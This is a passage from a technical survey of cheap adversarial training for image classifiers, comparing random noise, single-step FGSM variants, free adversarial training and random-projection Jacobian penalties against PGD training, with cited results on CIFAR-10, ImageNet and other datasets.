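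Another remedy is to evaluate the loss at both $x+\varepsilon u$ and $x-\varepsilon u$ and train on the point with the higher loss. The gradient term then no longer cancels, and the average penalty on CIFAR-10 becomes 1.4% of $\varepsilon\|g\|$, for two extra forward passes. That is nine times the penalty from plain noise in the example above, but it is still like adversarial training with a budget 70 times too small. Training on the worst of ten independent draws raises the average penalty only to 2.8% of $\varepsilon\|g\|$.

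A search confined to $m$ random directions has the same weakness, because those directions capture only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the gradient. Restricting PGD this way also saves no time, since each step still computes the full gradient before discarding most of it.

In some problems, a random subspace does make the search smaller. Nozawa, Poirion and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization*, trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, against the worst perturbation within a budget, with one perturbation shared by all the training examples. One of their datasets has 1,355,191 features, so the full search has that many variables. Their method changes the weights only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace at each step. A perturbation affects a linear classifier only through its dot product with the weights, so the search needs only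 $m+1$ numbers: the perturbation's dot products with the current weights and with each of the $m$ random directions. They prove that the smaller problem has nearly the same answer with high probability when $m$ is far below the number of features, and the method made their training faster. For a softmax regression without an inner maximisation, generating the random matrices cancelled the benefit. A few dot products cannot summarise how a deep network responds to a perturbation, so this saving does not carry over to deep networks.

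### Noise-trained networks under attack

Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, and it classified 95% of clean test images correctly but none under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on noise without any gradient step and found no significant robustness against larger attacks. The noise also reduced clean accuracy much less than gradient steps of similar size do. Both results fit the expansion above, because moving in random directions barely changes the loss and so gives the network little to adapt to.

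Noisy inputs also lie farther from the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ budget cube than attacked ones. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) ran $\ell_\infty$ PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 against a network trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks. The resulting perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.64, just short of the 1.71 at a corner of the cube. Uniform noise from the same cube has a length of about 0.99, with very little variation between draws, so training on it almost never includes perturbations as long as the attack's.

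Some defences add noise when the network classifies an image, whether or not they also add it during training. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker takes the noise into account. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images, then added noise to the attacked images before classifying them. This restored accuracy to about 85% against PGD that ignored the noise. When the attacker took one adaptive step, designed for a different kind of noise, accuracy with Gaussian noise was only 23.8%. With unlimited adaptive steps, the attacker could reduce accuracy to zero.

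Training with the noise does better than adding it afterwards. Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested RobustNet, a network with random noise in front of every convolutional layer during training and use. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each PGD step lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and using more draws had little further effect. The network was clearly more robust than an ordinary one in their tests, but they concluded that the noise obscures its gradients by randomising them, which makes its true robustness hard to measure. They also concluded that noise in the input alone would not have been enough.

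Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) show in *DIGN* how much accuracy under attack can depend on noise at test time. They started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding Gaussian noise to its inputs without retraining lowered this to 39.04%. They then inserted small modules and trained these against PGD with the noise present, which raised accuracy to 69.99%. Removing the noise at test time lowered it to 37.38%, below that of the original network.

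So the modules did not make the underlying classifier more robust. The gain comes from the noise and the network together, and part of it may reflect the difficulty of attacking a network whose noise keeps changing, since in tests this version lost accuracy as the attacker averaged over more noise draws. The method also doesn't reduce the computation needed for the attack search. Its training attack takes ten steps with four noise draws each, or 40 forward-and-backward passes per update.

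### A single gradient step with a random start

If noise is cheap but blind to the gradient, an obvious compromise is to take one gradient step and use noise to vary where it starts. The single step that turned the panda into a gibbon is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and training with it costs 2 units. De Jorge and colleagues write the whole family of single-step methods as

$$\delta=\psi\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big),$$

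where $\eta$ is the random start, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\psi$ either clips the result to the budget or leaves it alone.

| Method | Random start $\eta$ | Step size $\alpha$ | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | $\varepsilon$ | not needed |
| R+FGSM | $\varepsilon-\alpha$ with random signs | below $\varepsilon$ | not needed |
| RS-FGSM | uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ or slightly more | yes |
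| N-FGSM | uniform between $-k$ and $k$, usually $k=2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | no |

Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM, which gave little protection against multi-step attacks. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter achieved much better results in 2020 with RS-FGSM, which starts from a random point anywhere in the ball. In N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a change to the training image rather than part of the attack. The budget then applies only to the gradient step, so the noise can be larger than the budget.

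For a colour value of 100 and a budget of 8, RS-FGSM might start at 105. If the gradient is positive, a step of 8 raises the value to 113 and clipping returns it to 108, so the gradient step adds only 3. N-FGSM might start at 112 and step to 120, and it doesn't clip the result to the budget. Its training images can differ from the originals by up to 24, three times the budget.

Clipping explains why RS-FGSM cannot simply use more noise. With a step of size $\varepsilon$ and noise within the budget, the gradient contributes $0.75\varepsilon$ per colour value on average. Doubling the range of the noise lowers this to $0.5\varepsilon$, because many values reach the edge of the ball before the step begins. When De Jorge and colleagues added more noise before clipping in training, the perturbations became more like pure noise and robust accuracy fell. Without clipping, the gradient step always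 keeps its full size.

Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, had already proposed noise without clipping, though only up to $\varepsilon$. They argued that plain FGSM can only reach the corners of the budget cube, and that a network can overfit to such a narrow set of perturbations. Moving the cube's centre at random gives the network a much wider variety. They also warned that single-step training often masks a network's gradients, so that the network withstands PGD but fails against gradient-free attacks. They therefore tested every network with both kinds of attack and took the lower accuracy as the result.

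### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often seems to go well for several epochs (passes over the training data). Then accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and may exceed accuracy on clean images. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network resists the one-step attack it trains on but has almost no defence against attacks that take several steps. Clean accuracy stays roughly the same, so measuring it alone does not reveal the problem.

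In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes. The network had been trained with steps of 8/255. A step of 6/255 did little damage, but a step of only 2/255 sharply reduced accuracy. The loss therefore rises steeply near the image and falls again before the training distance of 8/255. FGSM's single step passes over this peak to a region of low loss, while PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at the peak.

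Training on fixed-size steps encourages a curved loss surface. The loss is measured only at the end of the step, so the network can lower it by bending the surface at that distance, which may be easier than lowering the loss throughout the perturbation ball. Once the surface has bent, the gradient at the original image no longer points towards the worst perturbation. FGSM then produces harmless training examples, so further training doesn't correct the bend.

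The change can be detected shortly before the accuracies diverge. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at the start and end of the step. Single-step training already computes nearly everything required for this. In one run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM around batch 3,825.

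The cause of this collapse is still in dispute. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that controls a network's predictions. On that account, the network learns to recognise the FGSM perturbation as such a pattern. The perturbation depends on the correct label and can reveal it, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) looks for the cause in the network's weights.

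### What the noise prevents

A random start makes it harder for the network to arrange the loss around one fixed perturbation. The smaller amount of noise that RS-FGSM allows may only postpone the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues report 30-epoch training runs in which FGSM had collapsed by epoch 16 and RS-FGSM by epoch 24. RS-FGSM is more likely to collapse with longer training or a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, an RS-FGSM network trained with a budget of 8/255 had 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts at that budget. A network trained with 12/255 had 0% accuracy under the same attack. The threshold seems to be close to 8/255, since the paper elsewhere lists that budget among those where RS-FGSM fails.

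N-FGSM did not collapse at any budget tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), although the largest budgets sometimes required different settings. Without the noise, robust accuracy was zero even with a larger gradient step. With noise up to $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% robust accuracy but a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero, so a larger step apparently needs more noise.

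These results count against an earlier explanation of why random starts help. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had suggested that the start itself was unimportant, and that RS-FGSM worked because it produced shorter perturbations, over which the loss stays nearly linear. If the noise and the gradient's signs are roughly independent, a typical RS-FGSM perturbation with a step of $\varepsilon$ is 0.82 times as long as an FGSM perturbation in Euclidean norm, and a typical N-FGSM perturbation is 1.53 times as long. N-FGSM, the method that avoids the collapse, therefore produces the longest perturbations of the three.

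De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface of N-FGSM networks remained smooth, much like that of networks trained with GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy. GradAlign penalises differences between gradients at nearby points and requires about three times as much computation as FGSM training. Noise seems to have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. The expansion above makes this plausible because the noise penalises curvature, which may matter more here than its negligible effect on the gradient. But the expansion holds only for small perturbations and does not predict when a collapse will occur, so it gives a reason to expect some smoothing but does not prove that training is safe.

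On ImageNet, the noise made little difference except where plain FGSM collapsed:

| Accuracy under PGD on ImageNet | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

At the two smaller budgets, N-FGSM and plain FGSM are within half a percentage point of each other, so the noise helps mostly by guarding against the collapse.

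### Free adversarial training and the costs compared

Shafahi and colleagues removed the cost of the search in another way. The backward pass that computes the weight update can also compute the input gradient at almost no extra cost, and their "free" adversarial training uses both. For each batch of images, it repeats the following $m$ times:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch.
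2. Update the weights.
3. Add $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the input gradient to the perturbation, and clip it to the budget.

The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of updates constant. Each attack step uses a slightly outdated gradient because the weights change just before the step, but the perturbation can still build up over several steps.

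More repetition made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. With $m=2$, accuracy was 91.5% on clean images and about 34% under 20-step PGD. With $m=8$, it was 86.0% and 46.8%, close to the results of 7-step PGD training, which took about seven times as long. On CIFAR-100, free training with $m=8$ was more accurate than 7-step PGD training both on clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and under attack (about 26% against 23%). Free training also produced an ImageNet network with 40% accuracy under PGD in two days on four graphics processors.

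The main CIFAR-10 results, all for a budget of 8/255, are:

| Training method | Training cost | Robust accuracy | Attack in the test | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.0% | PGD, 20 steps | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Free, $m=8$ | 1 | 46.8% | PGD, 20 steps | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps | Shafahi and colleagues |
| RS-FGSM | 2 | 46.1% | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | de Jorge and colleagues |
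| N-FGSM, $k=\varepsilon$, $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$ | 2 | 49.7% | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | de Jorge and colleagues |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 48.1% | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | de Jorge and colleagues |

The two groups used different networks, attacks and training schedules, so only rows from the same group are directly comparable. The cost column is also per update, so it leaves out how many updates a method needs. De Jorge and colleagues had to train the free method for 96 epochs on CIFAR-10 to get results comparable with 30 epochs of the others, and it still collapsed at larger budgets on all three of their datasets.

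PGD training still has an advantage over N-FGSM, and it widens as the perturbation budget grows. De Jorge and colleagues report that a 10-step PGD attack takes ten times as much computation as an N-FGSM step. With the weight update included, the ratio for training is 11 to 2, or 5.5 times as much. Two-step PGD needs less computation, but in their tests it also collapsed at larger perturbation budgets.

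### Cheap training in 2025 and 2026

N-FGSM works well on the usual datasets, but not on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their N-FGSM network kept 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, hardly more than the 0.4% of plain FGSM. They searched for better settings of the existing methods and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. If each new dataset needs its own search for settings, the search uses up much of the computation that single-step training saves.

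Their own method, SORA, reached 35.5% on PathMNIST. It starts from random noise and takes a single gradient step, but adapts the size of the step to the curvature of the loss. From the previous batches it keeps a running estimate $v$ of how far the gradient persists along the step: $v=1$ if the loss is linear, and $v$ falls as the loss bends. The largest allowed step is

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big),$$

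with $\alpha_0=0.02$ and $\alpha_{\max}=2\varepsilon$. (If $v$ reaches 1 or more, the step is $\alpha_{\max}$.) At a budget of 8/255, the limit is 16/255 when $v$ is above about 0.68, and about 5/255 when $v$ is zero. The method then draws a separate step size for every colour value, evenly between zero and $\alpha^*$. As the estimate uses gradients that training computes anyway, the cost remains about 2 units.

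The random step sizes contributed little to SORA's gain on PathMNIST. In an ablation that removed one component at a time, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 45.6% for the full method, 45.4% without the random step sizes, and 17.2% without the adaptive limit. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive limit hardly mattered because SORA used the largest step almost throughout. Noise may be enough when the loss surface is well behaved, but measuring the curvature and responding to it appears safer on harder data.

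Running the attack search inside the network takes less computation. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) perturb the features in an intermediate layer, so each attack step skips the layers before it. In their timing test, perturbing features after the third layer instead of the first cut the time from 1.18 to 0.44 seconds, but accuracy under PGD fell from 97.1% to 39.5%. The 97.1% is not comparable with the figures above, because the attacks targeted the original network without the module that the group had added to protect it. Wu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the module could reduce robustness to that of the original network.

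For comparison with multi-step training, Ye and colleagues trained a fairly small CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured 52.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 49.0% under AutoAttack. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked several of the best publicly available networks at 8/255 and measured accuracies between 66% and 71%. Most of these networks are much larger than the one Ye and colleagues trained, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the attack search alone.

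### Random directions and chosen ones

A training method that can afford only a few directions could also select them instead of drawing them at random. Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Which Directions Matter?*, study this choice in affine robust optimisation, where the objective is linear in the perturbation. They begin with a dictionary, a finite list of candidate directions $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and select a set $S$ of at most $B$ of them. The allowed perturbations are combinations of the selected directions with nonnegative weights that add up to at most $r$. If $s$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the perturbation, the worst case is

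$$r\,\max\Big(0,\;\max_{i\in S}a_i^{\top}s\Big).$$

Only the selected direction that aligns best with $s$ matters, so a good selection needs at least one well-aligned direction for every gradient likely to occur. The greedy method builds the selection by repeatedly adding the direction that most improves the average alignment over a set of test gradients. It guarantees at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible average, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

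In one experiment they trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed image network, using dictionaries of up to 15,000 candidate directions. They aimed to cover 99% of what the full dictionary covers. The greedy method needed 10 directions out of 2,000, and 30 out of 15,000. Random selection did not reach 99% with 50 directions. They estimate that it would need 9,208 directions from the dictionary of 2,000, but this cannot be right for selection without repeats, because 2,000 selections would include the entire dictionary. The estimate is close to the number of draws needed to see 99% of the dictionary when repeats are allowed.

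Greedy selection did not always beat random selection. A second experiment used 64 integer optimisation problems and counted a solution as a success if it violated no constraint under any perturbation in the full dictionary. With 5 directions, the two greedy methods succeeded on 59% and 63% of the problems, and random selection on 37% on average. With 10 directions, random selection was ahead, at 60% against 55%, and with 15 it reached 70% against 53% for the better greedy method. The greedy success rates fell as the number of directions grew, because the group selected each set of directions separately and the larger sets did not extend the smaller ones. Random selection was much less predictable, with success rates that varied widely from problem to problem.

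These random selections had an advantage over random directions in the input space because they came from a dictionary of relevant candidates. In the image experiment, the group built that dictionary with projected gradient ascent, so the gradient search still happened, but at an earlier stage. According to the paper, the result is too optimistic if the dictionary lacks the true worst directions.

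## Penalising sensitivity measured by random projections

Random directions make weak attacks, but they are good for estimating how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in the input. Training can add this estimate to the loss as a penalty. This requires no attack search, and the network trains only on the original images. It takes about 1.3 to 2 times as long as ordinary training. The resulting networks are harder to fool than ordinary ones, but in a direct comparison they were much less robust than PGD-trained networks.

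### What a small Jacobian limits

A classifier with $C$ classes computes $C$ scores, or logits, $f(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest. The Jacobian $J$ has one row for every logit and one column for every input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that coordinate. For a small perturbation,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta.$$

The lead of the correct class $y$ over another class $c$ then changes by about $(J_y-J_c)\,\delta$, where $J_y$ and $J_c$ are the rows for the two classes. This change has a simple limit:

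$$|(J_y-J_c)\,\delta|\;\le\;\|J_y-J_c\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Suppose the lead is 2 and the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is 4. If the network were linear, no perturbation shorter than 0.35 could close the lead. Reducing the norm to 1 would raise this bound to 1.41.

Robustness depends on the top logit's lead over the others as well as on the Jacobian norm. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both the lead and the Jacobian by ten, so every prediction stays the same and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. The ordinary loss discourages this shortcut because it rewards large leads, but a small Jacobian norm alone is still not evidence of robustness.

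The largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a perturbation is its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so

$$\sigma_1\;\le\;\|J\|_F\;\le\;\sqrt{C}\,\sigma_1.$$

The Frobenius norm overstates the worst stretch by a factor of at most 3.2 with ten classes and at most 32 with a thousand. This bound depends on the number of classes, not on the number of pixels as the shortfall of a random step does.

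Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, derive a similar condition from the Jacobian's singular values. They point out that an attacker can always choose a perturbation to suit the Jacobian after training, which is a reason to shrink all the singular values, but the network needs some of them to distinguish the classes. Their method trains a network's gradients to resemble those of an adversarially trained network. They report that it outperforms a Jacobian penalty, but it still requires an attack search to train the adversarial network.

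### One backward pass instead of C

A backward pass computes the derivatives of a single number, so a pass from one logit returns one row of $J$. The exact Frobenius norm therefore takes $C$ passes, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed the penalty as a defence in 2014, but they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately to avoid so many passes. Jure Sokolić and colleagues computed the full penalty in 2017 and returned to the layer-by-layer penalty for tasks with many classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida write in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) that the layer-by-layer penalty constrains the network more than a penalty on the full Jacobian does.

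Hoffman and her co-authors used a random projection instead, as Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had done in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017). They multiply each logit by the matching entry of a random vector $v$ and sum the products. This gives a single number, $v\cdot f(x)$, whose derivative with respect to the input is $vJ$, so one backward pass returns a random combination of all $C$ rows of $J$.

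Let $v$ be a random direction of length 1 in the $C$-dimensional output space. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[vJJ^{\top}v^{\top}\big]=\sum_{a,b}(JJ^{\top})_{ab}\,\mathbb{E}[v_av_b].$$

As with random directions in the input space, the products of different coordinates average to zero, and the square of each coordinate averages $1/C$. Only the diagonal of $JJ^{\top}$ remains, and its entries add up to the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Hence

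$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2\;\approx\;\frac{C}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big\|\frac{\partial\,(v^{(k)}\!\cdot f(x))}{\partial x}\Big\|^2$$

for $n$ independent draws $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(n)}$.

Hoffman and colleagues include the factor $C$ in the exact identity and in their algorithm but omit it from the printed formula for $n$ draws. *Likelihood Landscapes* (Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues, 2020) reprints the formula without it. Anyone who implements that version with the published settings gets a penalty ten times too weak on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times too weak on ImageNet. The proof by Varga and colleagues covers any random vector whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The formula needs no extra factor for such vectors because their average squared length is already $C$.

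With one projection, a training step runs as follows:

1. Run the batch forward and compute the ordinary loss.
2. For every image, draw $C$ numbers from a bell curve and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives $v$.
3. Run a backward pass from $v\cdot f(x)$ to the image, which gives $vJ$.
4. Average $C\|vJ\|^2$ over the batch, multiply it by $\lambda/2$, and add it to the loss.
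5. Run a backward pass from the total to the weights and update them.

The last pass has to differentiate through the earlier one, a technique that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 as double backpropagation. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Hoffman and colleagues used 0.01 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the penalty, a small MNIST network took about 1.3 times as long to train, and the mid-sized ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about twice as long, the largest increase they saw. That is similar to the time for a single gradient step, and about a quarter or less of the time for 7-step PGD training.

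### How noisy a single draw is

Take a network with two inputs, two logits and the Jacobian

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|J\|_F^2=9+1=10.$$

A random direction in the output space is $v=(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$ for a random angle $\varphi$, so $vJ=(3\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$. The estimate is

$$2\,(9\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi)=2+16\cos^2\varphi.$$

The estimate is 18 when $v$ points along the first logit and 2 when it points along the second. Since $\cos^2\varphi$ averages one half, the estimate averages 10, which is the correct value.

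Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance of a single draw for any Jacobian:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{2C}{C+2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(JJ^{\top}JJ^{\top}\big)-\frac{2}{C+2}\,\|J\|_F^4.$$

In the example, the variance is $82-50=32$, so the standard deviation is 5.7, or 57% of the true value. They also show that, for any network and any data, the variance is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$ times the square of the true value. The standard deviation is therefore at most 122% of the true value for ten classes, and below 142% for any number of classes. The estimate is noisiest when the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, and every draw is exact when all $C$ singular values are equal.

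Training averages away the 122% error because each image gets its own draw and each batch uses new ones. In a batch of 100 images with similar norms, the error of the average is at most about 12%. The estimate is unbiased for every setting of the weights, so its gradient with respect to the weights is correct on average, as stochastic training requires. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) uses one draw per iteration to train networks that solve differential equations, and relies on the optimiser's momentum to smooth the noise over thousands of iterations.

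The average stays correct only if the penalty is proportional to the estimate. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) has the opposite aim of making a model of a physical system respond enough to its controls, so it penalises the amount by which the estimate falls short of a target. Suppose the target is 10 and the Jacobian is the one above. The true value meets the target, so the penalty should be zero. But half of all single draws fall short, and the average shortfall is $8/\pi$, about 2.5, so training keeps pushing the sensitivity up. Averaging five draws, as the method does, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

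The estimate's accuracy also depends on the kind of random vector. With random signs in place of a random direction, every draw in the example gives exactly $9+1=10$. But estimates from random signs vary widely when two classes have similar rows. Two identical rows, each with squared length 5, also have a total of 10, but the estimate is 20 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

Drawing a new vector every time keeps the penalty from always missing the same sensitivity. *ROAD* (2026) trains an image generator against a critic, a second network that rates many parts of an image separately. A common penalty for critics uses the gradient of the average rating, which amounts to a fixed $v$ with equal entries. If the gradients of the separate ratings cancel, this penalty is zero however sensitive each rating is. The paper replaces it with a random estimate of the full Jacobian norm, which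 is positive on average whenever any rating is sensitive.

### Measuring from the input side

The random vector can also lie in the input space. Let $z$ have $d$ independent entries from a bell curve with variance 1. The slope of the loss along $z$ is $g\cdot z$, which itself follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\|g\|^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot z)^2=\|g\|^2,$$

and the standard deviation of one draw is $\sqrt2$ times the true value. Averaging $m$ draws reduces it to $\sqrt{2/m}$, so an error of 10% takes 200 draws, for a small digit and a large photograph alike.

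This is consistent with the finding that a random step on CIFAR-10 has only 1.4% of the effect of the worst one. By Pythagoras, the squared slopes along any 3,072 perpendicular directions add up to exactly $\|g\|^2$. A random direction samples one of these terms without favouring any. The term is tiny on average, so a step in that direction barely changes the loss, but multiplying it by 3,072 gives the right total on average. The vector $z$ has this factor built in, because its squared length averages $d$. The result gives the gradient's length but not its direction, which is enough for a penalty but not for an attack. Squaring each slope before averaging also keeps the rises and falls from cancelling, as they do in noise training.

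For all the logits together, the identity becomes $\mathbb{E}\,\|Jz\|^2=\|J\|_F^2$. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, obtain it from noise: add noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, and compare the outputs before and after. As $\sigma$ shrinks,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\xi)-f(x)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\|J\|_F^2.$$

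*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) states an approximate version of the same link, without the squares. For a network with a single output, the average of $|g\cdot z|$ is about $0.80\,\|g\|$.

With normally distributed entries, the input-side and output-side estimates have the same variance, $2\,\mathrm{tr}(JJ^{\top}JJ^{\top})$. The output side takes less computation in practice because, as Walker and colleagues explain, it reuses the forward pass already run for the ordinary loss, while the usual software runs an additional forward pass for the input side. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) nevertheless uses the input side, where the product $Jz$ is the derivative of the outputs in the direction $z$.

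For the loss alone, a random estimate of $\|g\|$ is useful mainly when no backward pass is available. Penalising $g$ is not equivalent to penalising $J$, though. Varga and colleagues show that, with the usual logarithmic loss,

$$g=J^{\top}(p-y),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The input gradient is therefore also a projection of the Jacobian, along a direction that depends on the prediction. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, $p-y$ is close to zero and the penalty on $g$ almost disappears, however large $J$ is. Varga and colleagues suspect that this is why a penalty on $g$ needed more careful tuning in their experiments. A penalty on the full Jacobian keeps its force on images that the network already classifies confidently.

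### One projection against the exact penalty

Varga and colleagues compared the random estimate with the exact Frobenius norm on MNIST, using only 2,000 training images so that the penalty would matter more. Over ten runs, each with different training images, accuracy averaged 97.79% with one random projection (standard deviation 0.12 percentage points) and 97.76% with the exact penalty (0.13). Penalising the exact Jacobian of the predicted probabilities, rather than of the logits, gave 97.63%.

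They were interested in accuracy on clean images and tested no attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images, the projected penalty raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. With the full training set and the usual random flips and shifts of the images, the penalty hardly helped. Accuracy in single runs was 93.71% without the penalty and 93.74% with the weakest one, and every stronger penalty lowered it.

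Hoffman and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full MNIST training set with one projection, three projections and the exact norm. The differences in accuracy and final Jacobian norm were negligible over five runs of each. Together these experiments are good evidence that a single projection is enough, although both comparisons used small networks with ten classes. Neither group made the comparison for a thousand classes, where an exact penalty is hardly practical to compute.

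The penalty reduces the sensitivity it measures. On MNIST test images, the average Frobenius norm fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, reduced the norm to 4.6. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network called DDNet, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%.

### Robustness under attack

Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST networks with random noise, with PGD up to 32/255 per pixel, and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. The Jacobian penalty protected against noise better than the other regularisers they tried. It also beat their adversarial training baseline against both attacks.

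That baseline was very weak. It trained on single gradient steps of random size, at most 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The PGD attack in the test could move a pixel more than twelve times as far, and Mądry and colleagues had trained with perturbations up to thirty times as large. The comparison therefore shows an improvement over light single-step training but gives little evidence of how the penalty compares with the standard method.

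On CIFAR-10 the penalty again helped against noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack. When the group combined the penalty with adversarial training, the results under PGD were mixed at high error rates. The group suggests that PGD may be misleading because the penalty simplifies the loss surface that PGD searches. The Carlini-Wagner attack never fooled ResNet-18 on some images, and the group had not carefully tuned the attack's settings, so part of the measured robustness may come from a weak attack.

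For ImageNet, they report preliminary results from one run of ResNet-18 at each of four penalty strengths, including zero. Accuracy improved under both attacks but did not visibly change under random noise. They suspect the network already withstood noise well enough without the penalty.

Lin and colleagues, including Hoffman, later made the missing comparison with 10-step PGD training. They used PGD to attack networks with roughly equal accuracy on clean images. The attacks used 5 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 10 steps and a limit of 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

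| Accuracy, clean / under attack | Ordinary training | Jacobian penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDNet | 91.5% / 1.7% | 86.1% / 18.3% | 85.9% / 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 0.1% | 82.3% / 14.7% | 85.3% / 57.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 91.5% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 34.7% | 89.4% / 62.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 93.8% / 0.1% | 91.0% / 45.4% | 91.6% / 65.2% |

PGD training did best by a wide margin everywhere, although it used a much smaller budget than the test attack (3/255 on CIFAR-10). It also needs far more compute per step, so a fairer comparison is with N-FGSM, which needs about as much as the penalty and reached 49.7% on CIFAR-10 under a much stronger attack. The networks and training schedules differed, but a gap of this size suggests that a single gradient step is a better use of the same compute.

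To look for the reason, Lin and colleagues plotted the likelihood that a network implicitly assigns to images near a test image. After training with the Jacobian penalty, the likelihood was flat in random directions but much less flat in the direction of a gradient attack. PGD training flattened it far more in the attack direction than the penalty did.

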